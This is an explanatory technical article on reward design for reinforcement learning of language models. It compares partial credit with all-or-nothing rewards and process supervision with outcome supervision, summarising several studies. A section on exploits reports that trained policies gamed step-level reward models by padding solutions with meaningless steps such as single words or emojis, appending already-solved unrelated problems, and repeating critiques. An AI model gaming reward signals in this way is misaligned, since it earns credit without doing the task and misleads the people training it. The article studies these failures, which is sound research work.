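| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.0144 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 0.372 |
| All others | 0.69 | −1 | −0.56 | −0.386 |

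The mediocre output has the smaller advantage, but its score rises about 26 times faster because the policy produces it 30 times as often. The best output can even lose probability while its score is rising, if that score rises more slowly than the probability-weighted average. If "all others" stands for 69 outputs with a probability of 0.01 each, the average rises at about 0.108 and the best output's score at only 0.0144.

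If the mediocre output instead earns −1 like the rest, the average reward drops to −0.98 and the best output's advantage grows to 1.98. The best output's score then rises at a rate of 0.0198, while every other score falls slightly. A reward of −1 is too low for the mediocre output, which is better than the rest, but this error helps the model learn the best output.

The damage lasts because a policy learns very slowly once nearly all its probability is on one output. When that output is the mediocre one, the average reward is about 0.8 and the best output's advantage is only 0.2. If the best output's probability has dropped to 0.001 by then, its score rises at a rate of 0.0002. If the mediocre output had earned −1, the best output's score would have risen a hundred times faster than that at the start.

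Theorem 1 compares two training runs that start from the same policy. The first gives the mediocre output its true reward, and the second gives it the minimum reward. For any length of time T, the first run takes at least T longer to get close to the maximum reward if the best output's starting probability is small enough.

The theorem assumes a single prompt with a finite list of outputs, all equally bad except the best one and the mediocre one. It also assumes that training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps and that raising one output's score has no direct effect on any other's. These assumptions are narrow, and the detailed version also restricts the starting probabilities. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million and the mediocre output with one above 90 percent, so the theorem covers a policy that already produces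 the mediocre output nearly all the time. The example above is outside that range and illustrates only the mechanism.

The guaranteed slowdown is also modest relative to the length of the runs. If p is the best output's starting probability, the slower run takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), and the faster one takes at most another constant times p^(−1). Both times grow without limit as p shrinks, which is the main reason the gap between them can too. The ratio of the bounds grows only as p^(−1/13), so making p a million times smaller raises it about threefold.

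Simulations suggest that the effect also occurs well outside the theorem's conditions. Shang and colleagues started a small policy with a probability of 0.5 on the mediocre output and 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 on the best one. In each case, the policy first shifted toward the mediocre output and stagnated there, for longer when the best output had a lower starting probability. When the mediocre output received a reward of −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

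The common rule of thumb of choosing rewards that vary more across attempts would lead to the wrong choice here. The rule follows from earlier work showing that training is slow when a policy's rewards hardly vary. Giving the mediocre output its true reward of 0.8 produces more variation at the start than giving it −1, but the variation collapses later, when the policy produces little else.

Some mistaken rewards do almost no harm. An output that earns less than the policy's current average doesn't usually gain probability, and an output that the policy almost never produces has little influence on training, whatever it earns. If full success earns 1, for example, partial credit of 0.2 usually stops making an output more likely once the policy succeeds more than 20 percent of the time.

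The same scoring errors can therefore be harmless for one policy and harmful for another. Shang and colleagues trained several language models on the scores of 13 reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, and treated a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. One of the 13 picked the better of two answers 82.8 percent of the time. Training on its scores raised the true reward of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.22 but lowered that of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.95. Training on the scores of another of the 13, which was right only 77.8 percent of the time, improved both.

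### Failures that resemble the solution

Training a real language model to write one program also makes similar programs more probable. Shang and colleagues represent this effect by giving each output a list of numbers, called its features. The inner product of two outputs' features (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures how strongly training on one output affects the other.

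If the best and mediocre outputs have feature lists of length 1 with an inner product of 0.5, the best output's score rises at a rate of its own 0.0144 plus half of the mediocre output's 0.372, or about 0.20. If the mediocre output had a reward of −1 instead, the best output's score would rise at only 0.017, so partial credit makes it rise twelve times faster. With an inner product of −0.5, the mediocre output's contribution becomes negative, and partial credit makes the best output's score fall at about 0.17.

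The other theorems are consistent with this arithmetic. When the inner product is negative, the delay is longer than in Theorem 1, and from some starting points the policy never reaches the best output. When it is positive and large enough, rewarding the mediocre output causes no such delay. If the two outputs are extremely similar, not rewarding the mediocre one can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one, because making the mediocre output less likely also makes the best output less likely.

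Partial credit should therefore go to failed attempts that, when reinforced, make a correct answer more likely. A program with a correct plan and one wrong line probably qualifies, since it shares most of its text with a working program. If the method itself is hopeless, the program probably shouldn't get credit, however many tests it passes.

Li and colleagues tested whether partial credit for failed attempts makes a language model more likely to produce a known correct program. For each of 392 groups of failed attempts, they made one small GRPO update with the fraction of tests passed as the reward. The known program's probability barely changed. When they added a reworded correct program to the group, the known one became noticeably more probable, so their method could detect a useful update.

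In a sample of 20 problems, Li and colleagues updated the model on one failed attempt at a time and found that, in many groups, some attempts raised the correct program's probability and others lowered it. Under the language model's labels, 225 of the 392 groups had at least one harmful attempt with a positive advantage and at least one helpful attempt with a negative advantage. The probe measures the effect of only one update and tracks a single correct program per problem, so it would miss an update that favoured a different solution. Still, the result explains how a reward can give plenty of feedback without moving the policy towards success.

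### An easy constraint and a hard one

Shang and colleagues also tested their theory on instruction following. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two formatting constraints from the IFBench benchmark to each. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 16 prompts per step and 96 attempts at each prompt. They compared a reward that gave 0.5 for each constraint met with one that gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

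In one pair of constraints, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Before training, the model met one constraint much more often than the other, and with partial credit it learned only that easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether it happened to produce enough fully correct responses early on. An overseer who can do two runs might well prefer the all-or-nothing reward, because if the runs are independent, at least one will learn both constraints about 75 percent of the time.

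It is a little surprising that partial credit stalled learning here, because it still gives a higher reward for meeting both constraints than for meeting one. Once every response meets the easy constraint, the possible rewards are 0.5 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so both pairs give the same advantages. The harm must therefore have come earlier. While the policy was learning the easy constraint, it presumably became less likely to try responses that meet the hard one, just as the best output loses probability in the theorem.

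Another pair of constraints required the response to contain exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The model met both about equally often at the start, and both rewards worked well. Two other small models, from the Llama and OLMo families, showed the same contrast with other pairs.

In two exceptions, the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, yet it learned both quickly with partial credit. One pair required every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (‽), and at least seven names from a list. The other required an opening verb and a count from 10 to 50 that printed only the multiples of 7. The all-or-nothing reward also worked for one of these pairs but failed for the other. Shang and colleagues say it often fails when the model almost never meets both constraints at the start. A difference in starting difficulty therefore suggests that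 partial credit may stall learning but doesn't guarantee it. The researchers reported only pairs that illustrate typical behaviours, chosen from a larger number they tried, so the experiment doesn't show how common stalling is.

### A certain half

In all these cases a full solution earned the most but was hard to reach. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed can also make a reliable but incomplete answer earn more on average than a riskier attempt at a full solution, as with the policy that always passes 84 percent of the tests. But training doesn't always settle on the incomplete answer. Suppose a cautious program always passes half the tests, and an ambitious one passes all of them 40 percent of the time and none otherwise.

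If the policy tries each kind half the time, the average reward is 0.45. Cautious attempts have an advantage of +0.05 and ambitious ones average −0.05, so the policy gradually makes fewer ambitious attempts. But training also reinforces the ambitious attempts that succeed, which raises their success rate. If that rate passes 50 percent before the policy stops making ambitious attempts, training starts to favor them.

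Some reward designs encourage caution. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the fraction of tests passed. This was meant to reduce crashes and empty outputs. But a program that prints one wrong word always earns 0.6, while a serious attempt that passes every test 40 percent of the time and otherwise crashes earns 0.52 on average (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2).

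An overseer can make caution less attractive by giving less than proportional credit for partial success. *RefineRL* (2026), on competitive programming, counts the tests that a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total number of tests and squares the result. Passing only the first half of the tests then earns 0.25 instead of 0.5, so a program certain to do that earns less on average than one with a 40 percent chance of passing them all.

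Alternatively, the overseer can keep all partial credit small. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) starts from −10 for a program that fails completely and adds 0.1 for each stage a program completes, such as loading the data or training the model. A separate copy of the language model inserts the print statements that mark these stages, so the agent can't earn credit by printing them itself.

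### When 0.01 counts as much as 1

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation made the best of eight failed *ExecCritic* repairs count as much as a full success. The same happens with a credit of any size. Suppose one of eight attempts earns c and the other seven earn 0. The average is c/8. The lone attempt is 7c/8 above it and the others are c/8 below it, so the standard deviation is

√{[(7c/8)² + 7(c/8)²] / 8} = √7 · c/8

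Dividing 7c/8 by this gives √7, or about 2.65. The c cancels out, so a lone credit of 0.01 among seven zeros changes the policy exactly as much as a lone success. (Training code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only if the credit is also tiny.) In a group of n attempts, the advantage is √(n − 1), or about 3.9 for 16 attempts.

Once one attempt succeeds, a small partial credit no longer gives an incomplete attempt a positive advantage. If the rewards are 1, 0.01 and six zeros, the success has an advantage of 2.65, the attempt with partial credit has −0.35, and the zeros have −0.38. Training then discourages the attempt with partial credit almost as strongly as those with none. If the credit were 0.5 instead of 0.01, the incomplete attempt would have an advantage of +0.90, and training would reinforce it along with the success.

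In GRPO, a very small partial credit guides the policy on each problem until the policy starts to solve it, then stops having an effect. This is useful, but on problems that the policy never solves, even a credit of 0.01 for the wrong kind of failure acts at full strength in every group.

*Physics-R1* (2026), a project on olympiad physics, recommends an all-or-nothing reward partly for this reason. Such a reward gives the advantages in a group only two values. The alternative, a five-component reward, also ranked wrong answers against each other and could place one above another for its formatting. After 60 training steps, the all-or-nothing reward was ahead.

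### What code-training projects chose

In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 24,000 programming problems. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint*, the model earned a reward only if its program passed every test, and for problems with many tests, only the 15 hardest counted. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* attributes this rule to a worry that partial rewards would lead to reward hacking, meaning high scores earned in unintended ways. DeepCoder solved 60.6 percent of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a standard benchmark, on a single try, up from 53.0 percent for the model it started from. A later project, described in Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, also used 24,000 problems and a reward based on the outcome.

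DeepCoder's gain shows that an all-or-nothing reward can work at this scale, but without a matching run that used partial credit, we can't tell whether partial credit would have done worse.

Li and colleagues compared the two directly by training three models and changing only the reward. They trained for 768 steps on 3,521 problems, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. They used both GRPO and RLOO, a similar procedure that compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one try and in at least one of 16 tries.

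| Model and procedure | One try: all tests | One try: fraction of tests | 16 tries: all tests | 16 tries: fraction of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first row, partial credit gave a clear lead early in training, but the lead later disappeared. On a single try, three of the four final comparisons are too close to mean much. With 16 tries, partial credit finished about two points behind in every comparison. The policy may have concentrated on fewer kinds of program, as we would expect from the theory of mediocre outputs, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

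Partial credit also didn't increase the number of training problems solved. In the first row, the outcome-reward and partial-credit runs had 2,650 solved problems in common, and 774 went unsolved in both. Another 52 were solved only with the outcome reward, and 45 only with partial credit. A shortage of feedback can't be the reason, since 47.2 percent of the attempts in groups with differing rewards scored between 0 and 1.

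Part of the trouble with partial credit is that most tests are easy. *Beyond Binary* found that for 53 percent of the problems in TACO, a large set of programming problems, an untrained Qwen3-8B passed each of more than nine tenths of the tests over 80 percent of the time. If a problem has 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones, and the average attempt passes about 16.3 of the 20, the average score is about 0.815. Training then discourages an attempt that passes both hard tests but fails four easy ones, because its score of 0.80 is below average. It encourages an attempt that passes all the easy tests and neither hard one, which scores 0.90.

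*Beyond Binary* weights each test by how rarely the current policy passes it, and lowers that weight if many other tests are about equally hard, so that many easy tests don't outweigh a few difficult ones. A separate outcome reward keeps full success as the main goal. This combination beat the outcome reward alone and learned reward models, by up to 8.83 percentage points on a single try.

Li and colleagues also weighted tests by difficulty but saw no improvement. Their model solved 40.4 percent of problems in one try and 55.3 percent in 16, both slightly lower than with the outcome reward. They sorted tests into three fixed levels using other models' results and used no separate outcome reward, whereas the weights in *Beyond Binary* change as the policy learns. Those differences could explain why the results disagree, but so could the different models and problems. Also, 8.83 is the best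 result among many comparisons. On this evidence, weighted partial credit looks promising, unlike rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed.

Developers still use the plain fraction of tests passed as a reward. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which trains teams of language models to write code together, gives the whole team a reward equal to the fraction of tests its program passes. The model that writes the program gets its own reward, with a weight of 0.8 on that fraction and 0.2 on two basic checks of whether the program builds and runs.

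When repairing large pieces of real software, by contrast, running the tests takes a lot of computation. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists similarity and preference scores among the signals that projects add in this setting. Wei and colleagues scored repairs by text similarity, which let them select training problems from about 11 million code changes in public projects. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model for 1,600 steps.

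*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared this text matching with a language model's judgement of whether two repairs mean the same thing, and found that training on the judgement produced a better repair model. Text similarity was an unreliable guide below 0.5. That makes sense if partial credit helps only when the failure is close to a solution, since a repair that shares a third of its text with the developer's may share only routine lines.

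Results from mathematics are no more encouraging. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) supplemented the usual reward for a correct result (the outcome reward) with extra rewards at points within each answer. In its main experiments, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three versions with a low weight on the extra rewards came within 3 percentage points of the outcome reward alone over 14 runs each, and high weights did harm. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the outcome reward alone raised accuracy by 21 points, and no version with extra rewards had a higher average gain, though each version had only three to five runs. Extra rewards did help in some pilot runs with other training set-ups, so the result may not hold everywhere.

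### Partial credit first, full success later

Most of these comparisons started from models that could already solve many of the problems. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose problems that their model could not solve at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for it so that the model could not have seen solutions before. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries at each one.

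As expected, the model learned nothing from the outcome reward. When the reward was the fraction of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. This is probably because a program can pass many tests without checking for the sequence. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes all the tests where the robot should be accepted.

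Sun and colleagues then switched the partly trained model to the outcome reward. For about 450 steps, under 1 percent of its programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the final model could solve every test puzzle in the family.

Partial credit helped by raising the chance of full success slightly above zero. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts apiece, or 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a full success about every 13 steps. A lone success in a group of 16 gets a large advantage of 3.9. Removing the partial credit mattered just as much. Before the switch, a rare working program had to compete with many programs that passed most of the tests. Afterward, those programs all earned 0. Under the theory of mediocre outputs, they should earn 0 once the best output has some probability of its own.

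This also helps explain why the same schedule gained so little for Li and colleagues. Even with 16 tries, it reached 57.8 percent, compared with 57.6 for the outcome reward. Their model could already solve most of the training problems, so it hardly needed the first stage. However, Sun and colleagues found that a short period of partial credit made training faster and smoother for a model that succeeded occasionally, so partial credit can also help on problems the model sometimes solves.

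Shang and colleagues suggest varying the reward by problem as well as over time. An overseer could give partial credit on a problem until the first few full successes appear and then stop. But the overseer would have to notice when no successes are coming. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the fraction of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed every test. Switching to the outcome reward at that point would have brought back groups in which every attempt scored zero.

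## Can the good steps in a failed attempt be rewarded on their own?

Partial credit for a whole attempt reinforces its mistakes along with its good ideas. If the overseer scored each step separately, training on a program with a sound plan and a last line that makes it fail could make the model more likely to write such a plan and less likely to write such a line.

Process supervision scores each step of an attempt, while outcome supervision scores only the result. In mathematics, a step is usually a line or paragraph of the written solution. People can't read every step a model writes during training, so developers normally train another model to predict the scores. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model predicts whether the whole solution is right.

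Failed attempts contain plenty of good steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the steps of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to hard mathematics problems. Only 14.2 percent of the solutions reached the right answer, yet 73.1 percent of the labelled steps were correct. (The labellers usually stopped at the first wrong step, so the share would probably be lower over complete solutions.)

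### The first large comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision, using a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came with at least one wrong step. They trained one version of the model on its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and another to imitate solutions written by people.

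| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

Supervising only the answers produced nearly as many correct answers as supervising the steps, but the reasoning was much worse. One solution reached the correct number of face masks after claiming that there are "2 days in a day". The error rates for reasoning are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed. The 19.8 percent rate rises to 31.7 percent if one checker's objection is enough to count a step as wrong, and falls to 7.9 percent if both checkers must object.

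Uesato and colleagues also trained a policy on individual steps. The policy generated 96 candidates for the next step, a process reward model picked one, and the policy continued from there and later learned to imitate the resulting solution. This left 12.9 percent of final answers wrong and faulty reasoning behind 3.8 percent of the right ones. Picking whole solutions with an outcome reward model did just as well, at 12.7 and 3.4 percent. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps, since its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time but with labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on, 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely helps to produce a good result.

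Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, found a clear advantage for process supervision on harder problems. Their process reward model, choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it picked a correct one 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for an outcome reward model and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. Those two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. They attribute the earlier near-tie to the small number of step labels Uesato and colleagues had, fewer than 10,000 compared with their own 800,000 or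 so.

Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning and used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. A reward model can do that well and still be a poor source of reward for training, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

### Counting successful continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers soon looked for automatic ones. The usual method, used in the Math-Shepherd project, is to cut a solution off after a step, have a model continue from there several times, and count how many continuations reach the known answer. The step's "soft" label is the fraction that do, so six out of eight gives 0.75. Its "hard" label is 1 if any continuation reaches the answer and 0 otherwise.

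Testing every step of a 16-step solution with eight continuations each would take 128 continuations. A binary search needs fewer if the overseer only wants to find the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, which uses this kind of search. It tests a step in the middle, then looks later if some continuation succeeds and earlier if none does. For 16 steps, this takes about four tests, or 32 continuations.

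The labels are crude. If the model succeeds from a step 10 percent of the time, eight attempts from that step will all fail 43 percent of the time, and the hard label will be 0. But the labels measure how promising a step is, and they need no human judgement beyond the answer key.

### Where a step leads and how far it moved

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that even a perfectly accurate success rate is the wrong score for a step. They write Q(s, a) for the chance that the policy reaches the right answer after adding step a to the partial solution s. This number depends on the quality of the step and also on how good the partial solution already was. To isolate the step, they subtract the chance of success before it:

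A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the policy's average chance of success from s, and A is the step's advantage, or progress.

Beam search, which builds several solutions in parallel, illustrates the difference. At each stage, it tries a few next steps from every partial solution and keeps only the best results. In the paper's example, where the search can keep two, ranking by Q keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raised it by 0.20.

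Suppose a search is extending two partial solutions and can keep two of the results. The first solution has a 0.60 chance of success, and its two possible next steps change that to 0.70 and 0.55. The second has a 0.30 chance, and a good step raises it to 0.50. Ranking by Q, the chance of success after the step, keeps both continuations of the first solution and drops the step that improved the chance most. Setlur and colleagues instead rank by Q plus a multiple of the advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of success. With a multiple of 1, the scores become 0.80, 0.50 and 0.70, so the search keeps one continuation of each solution.

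The same sum can serve as a reward in training. Outcome reward makes every step of a failed attempt less likely. With the advantage added, a step that made progress can become more likely although the attempt as a whole failed. (The advantages along an attempt cancel in the same way as potential-based shaping rewards, so the policy gains nothing by undoing a step and repeating it.)

### Who should measure the progress?

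The obvious choice is to measure progress by the policy's own success rate. Setlur and colleagues show that this adds nothing to outcome reward. In their method, the training weight on each step is

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

Here π is the policy in training, μ is the prover that continues from the step, and α sets how much progress counts. If the prover is the policy itself, A^μ equals A^π. Since Q^π equals V^π + A^π, the weight becomes V^π + (1 + α)A^π. The term V^π is the same for every step the policy could take from that point, so on average it has no effect on the update. The average update is therefore the ordinary outcome update multiplied by 1 + α.

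Suppose the policy chooses equally often between two steps, one that leads to success 60 percent of the time and one that does so 20 percent of the time. Their advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Adding the policy's own progress with α = 1 doubles them to +0.4 and −0.4, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

This equivalence holds for the average over many attempts. In a single group of eight failures, outcome reward gives no signal, whereas continuing from each step may show that one step raised the success rate from 1 to 60 percent. But the overseer needs many further attempts to get that information, and some of those succeed and could have trained the policy directly.

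A different prover can add new information, provided its success rate depends on the step. Advantages are close to zero when the prover is so weak that it fails from everywhere, or so strong that it succeeds even after a useless step. Setlur and colleagues adjust the prover's strength by giving the policy K tries and counting a success if any try works. If each try succeeds with probability q, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table applies this formula to a good step that leaves q at 30 percent and a bad one that leaves it at 10 percent.

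| Tries | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| 32 | almost 100% | 97% | 3 points |

The best number of tries depends on the policy. If each try succeeded 1 percent of the time after the good step and 0.1 percent after the bad one, the chance of at least one success would differ by only about 4 percentage points with four tries, and by about 24 with 32 tries.

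A prover that can tell steps apart might still prefer steps that the policy can't use, if its method is very different. Setlur and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement from an update grows with how much the prover's advantages vary across the policy's possible steps, and shrinks when those advantages conflict with the policy's own. The proof assumes exact knowledge of both sets of advantages, which no overseer has. Still, it implies that a prover can be weaker than the policy and still be useful, unlike a teacher whose answers the policy copies.

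The first test was a toy task in which the policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. With progress rewards from a suitable prover, the policy needed about a tenth as many samples to learn as it did with outcome rewards, but only provers of intermediate strength helped.

They then trained models to predict a prover's advantages and used these predictions with Google's Gemma 2 models on mathematics problems. For the same amount of computation, beam search with the predictions was more than 8 percent more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking one with an outcome reward model. A prover that got four tries worked better than one that got two or 32. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

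In reinforcement learning, training with progress rewards matched the accuracy of training with outcome rewards using five to six times fewer samples, and its final accuracy was more than 6 percent higher. The trained policies had 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The best prover for both was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which they outperformed after a few updates. The trained policies also solved more of the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 tries.

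These are the strongest results in favour of rewarding good steps in failed attempts. However, the sample count covers only the policy's training and leaves out the continuations needed to teach a model to predict progress. The starting policies could already solve many of the problems. In a later test, progress rewards failed to get learning started on a task that the policy never solved at first.

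### Correct steps and useful steps

Setlur and colleagues want a step's score to measure how much the step helps, whether or not it is correct. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the score should reflect whether the step itself is correct, not the ability of whatever model continues from it.

Continuations can mislabel a step in either direction. If a solution contains the step 7 × 8 = 54 and a capable model corrects the error in five of eight continuations, the hard label marks the step as correct. If a solution to a very difficult problem begins with the right idea but none of eight continuations can finish it, the label marks the idea as wrong.

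Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained process reward models on labels from three sources. They tested how often each model picked a right answer from eight solutions and how well it found the first error in a solution.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers picked | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
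| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Of the three scorers, the one trained on labels from continuations was the best at picking answers and the worst at finding errors, while the one trained on human labels was the reverse. The differences were large for finding errors but small for picking answers, where a simple majority vote beat all three with 66.2 percent. This is partly because the policy often reached right answers through faulty reasoning, more often on harder problems, and a scorer that overlooks the faults has an advantage when only the answer counts.

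To fix this, they kept a solution for training only if the continuations and the judging model agreed on where the first error was. About 40 percent of the data remained, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judging model's labels. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on a larger collection filtered the same way reached 67.6 percent on picking answers and 73.5 on finding errors.

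The best argument for judging steps by usefulness as well as correctness is that a solution can be correct at every step and still get nowhere. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to mark a step "positive" only if it was correct and advanced the solution, and "neutral" if it was merely correct. In the first phase of labelling, solutions were built one step at a time, continuing from a neutral step when no positive one was available. Many got stuck in endless runs of reasonable steps that "made frustratingly slow progress". But the best method for combining step scores into a score for the whole solution counted neutral steps as positive, so whether every step made progress evidently didn't matter much for choosing among finished solutions.

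Wrong steps can also be useful. Someone looking for a formula may guess one, test it on a small case, and use the error to work out what the right formula must contain. Setlur and colleagues think a policy may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. A scorer that penalises every false statement would discourage useful guesses as well as careless errors. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) similarly argues that a search that judges an unfinished solution only by its steps so far can overlook where they lead.

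Which score is better depends on what the overseer can check. If a program reliably verifies the answer and the overseer wants more right answers, usefulness is the better target. But any flaw in the answer check also affects the usefulness score. If the tests accept a program that cheats, steps towards the cheat count as progress. Correctness labels from people don't depend on that check, which matters when the answer is hard to verify or when someone will rely on the reasoning, as a student does. Uesato and colleagues recommend process supervision for such cases. They add that it gives a system less reason to tamper with its own evaluation, since the reward for an action doesn't depend on the action's later effects.

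### How policies exploit step scores

A policy that earns reward for each good-looking step can earn more by writing more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. Training on outcome reward alone raised its accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems from 24.9 to 30.6 percent. When they added a process reward model's scores, accuracy fell to 11.2 percent after one pass through the data. The policy had begun to fill its solutions with tiny steps, some only a single word or an emoji.

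In one solution, the step "nothing" earned 0.13. The training runs gave a correct answer a weight of 5, so 39 such steps would be worth slightly more than solving the problem. The process reward model was trained on continuation labels, which measure how good the position is after a step. A meaningless step leaves a good position almost as good as before, so it scores well, but it would score about zero on progress, which measures how much a step improves the position.

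Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. The first subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so an extra step can never add reward. The second subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The rewards from any step to the end then sum to that step's original score, and padding the solution afterwards doesn't change the sum. With both fixes, accuracy reached 31.4 percent, less than one percentage point higher than with outcome reward alone.

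Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that step scores should not be added up. Their process reward model, trained on human labels released by OpenAI, gave high scores to the general remarks at the start of a solution and low scores to faulty calculations. When the scores were summed, the policy learned to write the opening remarks and leave the problem unsolved. Cheng and colleagues instead assigned the lowest score in a solution to every step up to and including the one that received it, and zero to later steps. Training this way matched the performance of training on outcome rewards with about 30 percent as many updates. Their best model also used outcome rewards on a tenth of the data.

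The minimum rule and the threshold that Gao and colleagues used succeed largely by locating and punishing bad steps, at the expense of the original aim of rewarding good ones. When a solution contains an error, the minimum rule makes even the good steps before the error less likely, much as outcome reward does, although it discourages the first wrong step most. The threshold likewise gives good steps no positive reward.

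Policies have found other weaknesses:

- In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies split simple operations into many small steps to raise the share of correct ones. Under a reward that divided by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into a single step. Without strict rules on format, they appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved, received a perfect score for it, and got almost every test problem wrong.
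- *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques that repeated the same critique over and over. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.
- *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found the same pattern of rising reward, repetitive text and falling accuracy with two kinds of step scorer. A third, which ties each step's score to the chance of a correct final result, avoided it.

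These reports come from different groups using different scorers, so one badly trained reward model can't explain them all. Most of the exploits work because the policy decides how many steps to write and where each one ends. Rewarding progress keeps padding from increasing the reward if the measurements are accurate, but a learned scorer can still count solving an irrelevant problem as progress.

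### Is there more to learn from steps than from outcomes?

Process supervision seems to provide much more information, since a solution with 20 steps yields 20 scores instead of one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions the extra scores make less difference than one would expect. If an overseer has many finished attempts and knows only the total reward of each, a standard fitting method can recover step rewards that add up to those totals. For any policy π, the error in its estimated performance is at most a constant times

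H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often π takes a given step in a given situation to how often the policy that produced the data does.

Errors in the fitted step rewards could go unnoticed if they cancel within each recorded attempt. Intuitively, though, if many attempts pass through the same situation and then continue differently, errors before and after that point can't cancel in all of them. Outcome data is therefore no worse than step data, up to factors that grow as a power of the attempts' length. Those factors can still be large in practice. For the same guarantee, the amount of data has to grow with the cube of the length, so attempts ten times as long could need a thousand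 times as much data.

Coverage is a bigger obstacle for language models. Suppose each of 20 steps requires a choice that the old policy makes correctly one time in ten. If different beginnings can lead to the same situations, as in a board game, C may be only about 10. For a language model, the situation includes all the text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same situation, and C could be as large as 10²⁰. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models that generate text token by token, the favourable measure of coverage essentially becomes the unfavourable one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that step labels are unnecessary for long written solutions.

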